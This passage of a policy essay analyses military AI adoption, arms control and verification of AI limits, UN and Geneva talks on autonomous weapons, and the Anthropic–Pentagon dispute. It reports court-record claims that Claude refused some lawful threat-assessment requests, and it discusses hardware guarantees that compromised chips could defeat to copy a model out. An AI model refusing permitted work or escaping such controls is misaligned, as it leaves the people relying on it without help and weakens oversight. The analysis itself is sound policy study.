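It also matters whether the rival would have built the weapon anyway. Fisher could see two other navies designing ships like his. Truman was right that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, and it was already trying. But when the United States rejected a pause in MIRV tests, the Soviet Union had not begun testing MIRVs. Its work on the missiles that later carried them started in 1969 and 1970, after the first American test in August 1968. American restraint alone might not have stopped that work, but a test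 ban might have kept either side from developing MIRVs it could rely on.

Adopting a weapon late is most dangerous when a state is already at war and has no substitute for it. Austria was at war before it had corrected its mistake, and its infantry had nothing else that could do the needle gun's job. In York's alternative history, the United States is also late, but it has a large stock of atomic bombs and is not at war with the Soviet Union. By this standard, Ukraine was in a position like Austria's and could not safely wait for guided drones.

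Governments also misjudged their rivals in most of these cases. Britain in 1909 and the United States in the late 1950s and late 1970s overestimated the other side. Armed services that want larger budgets have a reason to exaggerate a threat, and analysts may find it safer to warn of too much danger than too little. Austria, however, underestimated its rival. A government should therefore ask what evidence would show that a warning about a rival's military AI is exaggerated, without assuming that every such warning is.

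### Limits of the comparison with AI

Five famous cases cannot show how often early adoption helps the adopter. Including British radar, which helped the Royal Air Force survive the German air attacks of 1940, would make moving early look better. Poison gas would make it look worse, because Germany used it on a large scale in April 1915 and its enemies used it against Germany five months later. The three American cases are also not independent, because the missile build-up of the early 1960s helped to provoke the Soviet one, which became an argument for MIRVs. Statistical studies of arms races cover many more cases, but they do not record who adopted a weapon first. Hatz also notes that all lessons from nuclear history are limited because it happened only once and nobody can observe the alternative.

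Waiting could be safer with AI than it was with these weapons, because a lead in models is even shorter than the leads in these cases. But it could also be more dangerous, because reorganising an army around AI takes much longer than teaching soldiers to use a new rifle.

Like Britain when it built Dreadnought, the United States has the most to lose if a new weapon makes older ones less valuable. If cheap autonomous drones could replace expensive ships and aircraft, American success in developing them might help rivals that have fewer ships and aircraft. Fisher argued that others would build the new weapon anyway, and this argument is stronger for drones than it was for battleships because both sides in Ukraine already use drones in huge numbers.

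The missile gap, an exaggerated American estimate of Soviet missile strength, lasted four years, until satellites photographed the launch sites. Satellites cannot photograph software, so an exaggerated estimate of a rival's AI could last much longer.

Finally, none of these weapons could take actions that its owner had not ordered. The American test of March 1954 came closest. The bomb exploded with about two and a half times the force its designers had predicted, because they had misunderstood how part of the fuel would behave, and its fallout poisoned Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers corrected their calculations before the later tests. If an AI agent misbehaves inside a foreign network during a crisis, its owner might not get the chance to correct the error.

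## Could agreed limits reduce the risk more than adoption does?

A state that abstains alone has to rely on its other defences, and a state that adopts may find its rivals adopting too. Under an agreement, the state and its rivals accept limits together. To leave a state safer than adoption would, the agreement must cover the uses of AI that cause most of the danger, bind the rivals the state fears, and make it possible to detect cheating before the cheater gains an advantage.

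In the earlier game-theory example, with an accident risk of 0.5%, a state's total risk was 2% if both sides abstained, 4% if both adopted, and 7.5% if it alone abstained. Suppose both states have promised to abstain, and q is the probability that the rival is secretly breaking its promise. The honest state's risk is then (2 + 5.5q)%, which is lower than the 4% risk if both adopt as long as q is less than about 36%. An agreement can therefore be worth having even if a state seriously doubts that its rival will comply.

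Good inspections can't make up for an agreement that covers the wrong systems or binds the wrong states, though. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover an AI agent that breaks into power grids, and a treaty between Austria and Brazil would not reduce the threat China poses to the United States.

### Inspections that help an attacker

The calculation assumes that inspections do not harm the state that accepts them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this harm is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also help their governments attack it. If no level of access satisfies both sides, they will keep arming even though both would save money by stopping.

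One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors looking for banned weapons wanted to enter sites that also housed the security services protecting Saddam Hussein. He had reason to worry, because US spies worked under cover of the inspections, as American officials admitted in 1999.

In the invented example, if being inspected raises each state's risk by one percentage point, the agreement is safer than mutual adoption only if q is below about 18%. If it raises the risk by two points, the agreement is no safer even if nobody cheats. Closer inspection lowers q but increases the risk from being inspected, so an agreement is possible only if some level of access keeps both low enough.

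A rival could verify limits on battleships by counting them, which revealed little about how to sink them. But to confirm that a targeting program always waits for an officer's approval, inspectors might have to study the program itself, and a rival that studied it could learn which decoys fool it. The owner could also install a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

### Feasible and unfeasible limits

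In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Megan Lamberth used past successes and failures to study when arms control works. They argue that it depends on whether states want the limit, after weighing the weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and on whether the limit is practical. A limit is more practical if the line between permitted and forbidden is clear, if states can comply with it and check that others do, and if only a few countries are needed for it to succeed. They conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that limits on particular uses may be possible.

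By these criteria, automated nuclear launch is one of the better candidates for an agreed limit. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, those with secure forces gain little from automation, and requiring a person to give the order is a fairly clear rule. Autonomous weapons aimed at people provoke more public revulsion, but they can be cheap, so a limit would have to include many more countries and would still not bind armed groups. Decision-support systems are the hardest to limit because commanders value them highly and nobody has drawn a clear line between a person who decides with a computer's help and one who merely approves its recommendation.

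### What inspectors could check

Software is difficult to inspect because a forbidden program can look exactly like a permitted one from outside. Missiles sometimes posed the same problem. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the similar-looking SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads, which worked because both sides accepted what the measurement meant. AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are trying to work out what a model is doing from its internal workings, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between governments.

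Inspectors would therefore have to check the things around the software:

| Object of inspection | What inspectors could learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Where a state trains and runs its biggest models | What the models are for |
| Chip production and sales | Roughly how many advanced chips a state has | Smuggled chips, and small models that don't need them |
| Procedures | How a force tests AI and trains its officers | Whether units follow the rules in war |
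| Launch authority | Who is supposed to give the order | A hidden automatic mode |

Data centres and chips are the easiest to find, but they matter far more for training a frontier model than for using one. Training takes a huge number of chips working together for weeks or months, while a Ukrainian guidance module runs on a cheap chip inside the drone. A limit on computing power could slow the arrival of more capable models, but it would do little about the drones and targeting programs that armies already have.

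States can collect evidence about procedures without giving away secrets. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep a sealed record of every attack by a remotely operated weapon, including the operator's command. The force would give an international body only a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that anyone with the record can calculate but that reveals nothing about its contents. If a strike were later disputed, the state could produce the record, and the matching code would show that nobody had altered it. This avoids much of the harm that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors see a record only when they have a reason to. But the record can't show whether the operator thought about the decision, and a cheating state could leave its forbidden weapons out of the system.

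Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal limits, because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. They recommend confidence-building measures in the meantime, such as exchanging information about research and testing. These measures reduce the risk of misreading a rival by making each side's behaviour easier to predict. They don't require anyone to give up a weapon, but they also don't stop a rival from gaining an advantage.

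### Guarantees built into chips

Some researchers want to use AI chips themselves for part of the inspection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study commissioned by a British government research agency, describes a chip with a second processor sealed in beside it. This guarantee processor could confirm facts about how the chip had been used, or block forbidden work. A state might prove that a data centre had followed certain rules for training a model without handing over the model. If this worked, rivals could inspect each other more thoroughly while revealing less about their own systems.

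Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could expand fairly quickly, but states would need much more before they could rely on it for their security. First, they would have to agree on a design that neither side could secretly control. Existing commercial designs are unlikely to be secure enough, and a foreign design might contain a deliberate weakness. The NSA has been suspected of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. Rivals could design the processor together and make each other justify every choice. Or each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would shut down if their outputs differed. Both sides would still have to trust the casing around the part that compares the outputs, and physical seals are harder to prove secure than software.

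Somebody would then have to monitor the factories, keep a register of chips and data centres, and account for powerful chips made without the new processor. Aarne and Petrie also propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of testing at least one of n doctored devices is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63% for 1,000 doctored devices, 10% for 100, and 1% for ten.

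Sampling is therefore much better at catching a state that secretly trains a large model, which takes many chips, than one that secretly runs a model it already has. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a few compromised chips could be enough to break rules on using a model, and that a single one might be enough to copy a model out of the system. They would add other safeguards, such as cameras, staff from each bloc inside the factories, and help from intelligence agencies. But when the limit is on how armies use AI rather than how companies train it, small-scale cheating is the main problem, and the chips are least effective against it.

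### The summit in Spain and the UN votes

Governments have so far discussed principles more than inspections. In February 2026 they met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on responsible AI in the military domain. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China did. The nonbinding principles call for human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. A state can do all of these things alone, so the declaration may help armies that are willing to follow it behave better, but it gives governments no assurance about what their rivals will do.

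UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons have wide support, but they do not bind anyone, and a government gives up very little by supporting one. On 29 October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee (the First Committee) supported a resolution calling for negotiations on these weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, an Agence France-Presse report, lists the five votes against (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus) and says China was among nine abstentions. The result was almost the same as in December 2025, when the full Assembly passed a resolution on the subject by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

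Far fewer states supported a UN resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command than supported a broader one on military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the First Committee passed the nuclear resolution in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The broader resolution received 166 votes the same day. Human control of nuclear launch may be one of the easiest limits to accept, but nuclear powers may still not want the UN to discuss how their command systems work.

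### The Geneva review conference

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which produced the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised the draft session by session. By September 2026 more than 70 states had accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month the experts reached consensus on a text, according to the Dutch foreign minister, whose announcement is reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous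 weapons* (2026). RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that consensus came only after American and Russian delegates had removed a requirement for a person to check targets preselected by AI before a strike.

When the full membership met on 16 November for a conference held once every five years, it had several proposals for what to do next:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating a treaty and finish within a year.
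- The Swiss chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol.
- The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding document.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, and no other state supported it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The dispute was partly about the European Union, an observer that Russia accused of making political statements. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had stalled on purpose, while the American delegates had sought consensus, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of the newspaper's report.

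The talks ended on 21 November with members agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The conference left open whether the instrument should be binding, and the experts will make a recommendation on this, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

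Around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The Guardian counted Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law, but National Public Radio listed France and Germany among the countries calling for one. A Reuters preview, relayed by Moise (2026) in *Armele autonome, în centrul reuniunii ONU la Geneva*, may explain the difference. It said Britain, France and Germany wanted negotiations but had not decided whether the result should be binding.

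China's position is also unclear. It abstained in the UN vote, but in Geneva it expressed support for a new protocol, or willingness to consider one. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Agence France-Presse that this ambiguity was deliberate. China says it favours a binding agreement "when conditions have matured", which lets it sound more cooperative than the United States without committing to anything.

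### The case for and against a treaty

American officials argue that existing international law already governs autonomous weapons, and they prefer guidelines to a treaty. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians whatever the weapon, so a commander who sends a drone to kill everyone in a market commits a crime whether or not the drone uses AI. A supporter of the American position could add that nobody has shown how to verify a ban, so law-abiding states would obey it and others might not. A badly drafted ban might also cover automatic air defences that ships have used for decades.

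Russia did not explain its position publicly before the conference, although it had opposed a binding agreement in the past. Its objections during the week were mostly procedural. That makes it hard to tell whether any wording would satisfy Russia, or whether it wants no treaty while it is fighting in Ukraine.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, argues that autonomous weapons create a problem those laws don't fully solve. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit or when, whereas someone who fires a bullet has a good idea of where it will go. The law requires attackers to judge whether a target is military and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, which is hard when the target is unknown. The Red Cross therefore wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict or control,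 ban those aimed at people, and restrict the rest.

Supporters of a treaty also say time is short. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned that safeguards become harder to establish the longer states wait, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. This is plausible, because armies will resist giving up weapons they have built their plans around. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said states can agree on a treaty in 15 months and do not need five years of talks.

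The Red Cross has the better argument on the law, since a general duty to judge each attack gives engineers no standard for how predictable a weapon must be. The American argument is stronger on security, although it also applies to guidelines, which are no easier to verify. A treaty would probably help most in preventing accidents and harm to civilians, by requiring its members to test their weapons and limit where and for how long they operate. It would protect states much less against defeat by a rival, because the countries with the most advanced weapons could stay out or cheat. It would also not cover decision-support systems, cyber agents and nuclear command, unless they formed part of an autonomous weapon.

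Willing states could write a treaty outside the Geneva forum, without the objectors, as they did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia never joined that ban. Ukraine, which also stayed out, received American cluster munitions in 2023, and Lithuania withdrew from the treaty in 2025 because it feared Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage sales and make some weapons disreputable. But for a country next to a hostile power that had not signed, joining would be almost the same as abstaining alone.

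### Steps between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China can address their own rivalry without involving 126 other governments. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It was not clear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

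A channel like this could help if an American AI agent strayed from a Chinese military network into the power grid. A quick message saying this was an accident might persuade Beijing to wait before retaliating, even if Washington did not explain the whole operation. But Beijing might not believe the message, because a state that had attacked the grid on purpose would send the same one. The message would be more convincing if it arrived before Beijing discovered the intrusion, or if it included a way to shut down the agent.

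The channel would be too slow for two automated systems that react to each other within a minute. It might still stop the fighting from spreading afterwards, if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. The two governments could make such a refusal less likely by listing in advance the kinds of incident that require a call and practising the procedure. Neither side would have to give up any use of AI, so the channel would require little sacrifice and no inspectors. But it can't make either military less able to surprise the other.

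The November understanding is more ambitious. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed at a meeting in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The US government-funded broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. American delegates in Geneva said the two leaders had discussed human control of autonomous weapons. This supports Bessent's claim that the subject came up, but it also comes from the American side and doesn't show what Xi accepted.

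Taken literally, the understanding would go much further than the 2024 Biden-Xi statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But if "always" has no exceptions, even for warships' automatic air defences, both countries are already in breach. If being "involved" just means that a person switched the system on, the understanding permits almost every autonomous weapon. It would also permit an officer to approve a new target every three minutes.

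Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports the idea but told VOA that governments need to specify which decisions people must make. Otherwise, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said officials lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Writing some together would be a useful task for the new dialogue and would not require either side to reveal its software.

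The two countries could also agree on limits that the potential victim can check. For example, each could promise not to send AI agents into the other's nuclear command networks, which would rule out one of the most dangerous uses. Neither would have to admit foreign inspectors, because each already searches its own networks for intruders. A skilled intruder might go unnoticed, and a state that found one might not be able to prove who had sent it. But keeping the promise would not make either country's own networks less protected, because each could still use AI to defend them.

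## Can a state, or a supplier, accept some uses and refuse others?

A state can give up uses of AI one at a time, without an agreement. For example, it could promise to keep its AI agents out of a rival's nuclear command networks and still use AI for other purposes. A company can try to do the same by limiting what its customers do with its models. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon in 2026 and lost nearly all of the Pentagon's business.

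### Five uses compared

The ratings below are judgements and assume a state at peace, with secure nuclear forces and a capable rival. "Benefit alone" means what the state gains if its rival does not adopt the same use. "Ease of reversal" means how easily the state could go back to its old way of working.

| Use | Benefit alone | Harm if it fails | Threat to rivals | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
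| Defensive cyber work | High | Low on copies, high on live networks | Low | High |
| Logistics | Moderate | Usually low | Low | High until staff leave |
| Targeting support | Moderate, higher in war | High | Moderate to high | Moderate |
| Autonomous weapons | Moderate, higher in war | High | Low for close defence, otherwise high | Low once they replace crews |
| Nuclear launch decisions | Very low | Catastrophic | High | High in peacetime, none after a launch |

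Defensive cyber work is the best use to accept because a state gains from repairing its networks whatever its rival does, since human hackers exploit the same flaws as AI agents. A bad repair can shut down a network, but engineers can test repairs on a copy first. If the state later stops using the model, it keeps the repairs.

Better logistics saves money and gets spare parts to units sooner. A wrong delivery matters more in war than in peace, but somebody usually notices the missing parts. The state can go back to manual planning as long as it employs people who know how to do it.

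Targeting support is most useful in a war where the army has enough munitions to strike the targets it finds. Targeting errors can kill civilians or friendly troops, and a rival may fear that faster targeting would destroy its forces before they could disperse. An army that has cut a targeting cell from 2,000 people to 20 can't quickly rebuild it.

One argument for autonomous weapons is that piloted drones need many people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a Ukrainian or Russian strike mission needs three to six people for each small attack drone, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Autonomy would let the same people operate more drones and would keep the drones working under jamming. But the owner may be unable to recall a weapon that has lost contact, and an army that has replaced its pilots would need years to train new ones.

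A state with secure nuclear forces gains almost nothing by automating launch, and one error could destroy the country. The other ratings depend more on circumstances, such as Ukraine's need for guided drones.

### One model, several uses

These distinctions are harder to maintain when one model can do all five jobs. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of Anthropic's models. An officer permitted to use a model to summarise reports can also use it to choose which buildings in those reports to bomb.

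A state can still separate the uses by controlling what each copy of the model can access. A logistics assistant needs supply records but no connection to a strike system. The state can log requests and require new approval before anyone links the assistant to another network. Somebody has to check these controls, because the people who ask for each new connection will see it as convenient.

Separate permissions leave two problems. A rival can't see them, so it may treat a general-purpose model on a military network as a targeting system. And if every branch relies on the same model, a single hidden flaw could affect supply, intelligence and targeting at once. Using different models for the most dangerous jobs reduces the second risk, but takes some extra money and training.

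### Following, holding back and testing

A state can also accept a use but delay adopting it, for example by letting another country adopt it first and make the early mistakes. This works well for models, which spread within months, but badly if the leading country hides its accidents, because the follower then buys the system without learning about its faults. Waiting also leaves the follower short of experience if a war begins during the delay.

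CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. CSIS overstates Russia's progress, since the same paper says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has only come closest. But armies also learn from partial autonomy. CSIS itself recommends experimenting in American training and exercises, which a state can do without sending the weapons to war.

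That remedy resembles a second strategy, developing a capability without deploying it, as Sweden did for years with nuclear research. This strategy is weakest in a crisis, when a government is most likely to release a prototype but has the least time to finish testing it, and its troops have never used it in combat. If fielding takes three months, the weapon would also arrive too late for a war as short as Prussia's seven-week war with Austria. Meanwhile, rivals may respond to the prototype as if it were already in service, especially if deploying it requires only a software update.

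The third strategy is to adopt a system only after it passes tests that the state has set in advance. If the state sets them later, officials who have already paid for a weapon may lower the standard to fit the result. To be 95% confident that a weapon chooses a wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements, a military needs about 3,000 realistic trials without an error. If the supplier changes the model every month, the military has to repeat many of those trials each time.

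The Pentagon has adopted part of this approach. Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created in September 2026 to prepare the new autonomous warfare command, is meant to fund systems based on their results. Its leaders wrote in a letter that "evidence will decide outcomes", meaning evidence from competitions, exercises and combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. But the letter did not say when operational testing would begin. Combat performance is also a poor substitute for a safety test, because it can be measured only after the weapon is in use.

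A memorandum on drone defences that Hegseth signed the same month shows how urgency changes the test for approving a system. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and officials may grant interim approval when testing points to low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. These rules are sensible for a base under drone attack, and accepting another service's test results avoids wasted work. But the same rules would push officials towards approving weapons that search for and attack people, because a refusal would take more effort to defend.

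People also need to act on test results. In the GAO's survey of ten Pentagon AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, KJZZ reported. The department encourages them to deal with those risks in its principles for responsible AI, but it set out those principles in a memo rather than a binding instruction.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules for autonomous weapons bind the armed forces. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it with the current public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it does not ban them. Certain supervised defences against incoming attacks, among others, are exempt from this review.

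It also requires that people be able to exercise "human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself without anyone approving each target.

The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the reviews but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. That October, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Defense Department had said little about how it was carrying them out. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how strict the reviews are, or whether the department has rejected any weapons.

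In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. It is unclear whether Hegseth met the 3 September deadline. Trump also gave the NSA's director and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. If the methods are good, tests could become stricter even as deployment becomes faster.

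Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the rushed timetable in a letter to Hegseth (Gallego 2026). He wrote that the existing procedures help ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, can be stopped and resist enemy manipulation. He warned that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing American troops or an ally's civilians, so that the ally would restrict or close its bases to American forces. He gave no example of such a plot, but asked whether the Pentagon had studied the possibility. If the danger is real, the harm from weak testing could outweigh the weapon's benefit to the United States.

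Officials also disagree about what the rules cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. CSIS argues that people still apply the directive's definition mainly to drones and munitions, although the software commanding these weapons may soon select targets and order strikes without an operator. It wants the definition to cover that software explicitly. Its proposed wording would close one loophole but still leave out decision-support systems.

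Congress could make some rules more durable. A Senate panel had approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not waive these provisions if they became law.

### States that depend on an ally's models

Most states can't train a frontier model, so they have to use another country's or go without. NATO, for example, bought a version of Maven in 2025. A buyer can choose which tasks to give such a system, but it doesn't control updates, prices or whether the supplier's government will allow exports during a crisis. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, and Ukraine also lost access to some commercial satellite images.

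The United States will not accept such dependence itself. Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces rely on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A small ally would struggle to get the same guarantee from Washington. It can reduce the danger by using models it can download and run itself, although these trail the best closed models by some months and it would have to maintain them. It can also buy from two countries and regularly practise working without either system. An ally that does none of this adds a risk by adopting AI, because a political quarrel could disable part of its army.

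Refusing to buy the technology does not fully protect an ally either. If the ally hosts American bases, autonomous weapons may still operate on its territory or pass through it. Gallego asked Hegseth whether allied governments had been briefed about this. A host government can demand notice and set conditions for such weapons, but it may hesitate to enforce these terms if it depends on American protection.

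### Google leaves Project Maven

Suppliers have also tried to accept some military uses and refuse others. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven to help analysts find objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the image-recognition software. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter in 2018 saying their company should not be in the business of war. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review, but in June it announced that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year.

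Google then published principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would continue military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. Like a state practising selective abstention, it tried to accept some military uses and refuse others.

The Pentagon kept Maven going with other companies, including Palantir, and it grew into the targeting system that American forces later used against Iran. In February 2025, after less than seven years, Google dropped its explicit pledge not to build AI for weapons or such surveillance. Two of its executives wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. By the end of the year, Google's Gemini was available to Pentagon staff on GenAI.mil.

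### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic willingly supplied the military before its dispute with the Pentagon. The department began using its Claude models in March 2025, and the company signed a $200 million contract that July. In September 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department demanded that the model be available for "all lawful uses". By Anthropic's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In his January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth ordered the phrase "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts.

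Amodei still refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and Hegseth ordered officials to label the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The label had usually been associated with foreign adversaries. Thubron reported in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that defence contractors now have to certify that they do not use Anthropic's models in their military work.

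Anthropic's main argument about weapons is that today's frontier models are not reliable enough, in Amodei's view, to power fully autonomous ones. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he accepts that the military, not companies, must make operational decisions, and that he says the two exceptions concern broad areas of use, not particular operations. His argument about surveillance is different, because a more reliable model would make mass surveillance more effective and so more dangerous to privacy.

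The Pentagon argues that commanders must be able to count on a model to perform any lawful task. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary on the case, says the court record describes Claude refusing some requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. Officials also feared that Anthropic might change the model to block work the company disliked. A democratic argument also supports the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive.

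The Pentagon's case is strongest on unexpected refusals, which could leave an analyst without help in the middle of an operation. It is weaker on the two announced limits, because a commander who knows about them can plan to use something else. A tested copy that the company could not alter would remove the risk of later changes, though it would soon be older than Hegseth's 30-day target allows. The Pentagon could also have ended the contract without restricting what other companies used.

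Because the government relied on two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under the law that focuses on hostile or malicious conduct. She found that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, an American news report copied by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva.

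On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national-security work. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the second law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

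Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to reconsider, warning that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

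The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept using Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber work after the designation. That work fell outside the two uses Anthropic had refused. This shows that a model can be valuable for one job even if its supplier forbids another. It also makes it harder to believe that every use of Anthropic's technology was too risky for the department.

### Did refusal change what the military does?

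So far, the refusals have clearly changed which companies supply the military, but there is little sign that they have changed what it does. Maven continued after Google left, and most of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic to other companies by September 2026.

The effect on autonomous weapons is harder to judge, because the argument was partly about the future. In April the Pentagon approved new targeting guidance that envisions AI starting actions while people monitor it, and says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". Yet a Pentagon official said the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. If that is true, there was no existing practice for Anthropic's refusal to stop. The guidance took several years to prepare, so the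 dispute probably did not prompt it.

A refusal matters more when the military has few alternatives. As an invented example, suppose each capable supplier independently has an 80% chance of refusing a certain use. The military would have a 20% chance of finding a willing company if there were one supplier, and an 83% chance if there were eight, the number now authorised for its most secret networks. In practice the decisions aren't independent, because companies watch each other. One company's refusal could persuade others to hold out, or its punishment could frighten them into agreeing. Trump's June memorandum encourages agreement by telling agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policy, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

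Refusal could make a weapon more dangerous if the military replaces a careful supplier with a careless one. But it could also make the weapon safer if the search for a replacement gives testers more time, or if the public argument leads Congress to set limits.

Three kinds of evidence would show whether the Pentagon changed its practice or only its supplier. Its plans from before and after the dispute would show whether it had delayed, altered or cancelled any autonomous weapon. The new suppliers' contracts would show whether they had kept similar limits in different words. Records of strikes would show whether officers took longer over each target or rejected more recommendations after the switch. The Army aims to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and other systems by the 2028 fiscal year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through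 Project Agincourt*. If those weapons arrive on schedule and choose targets with another company's frontier model, Anthropic's refusal will have changed little except the supplier.
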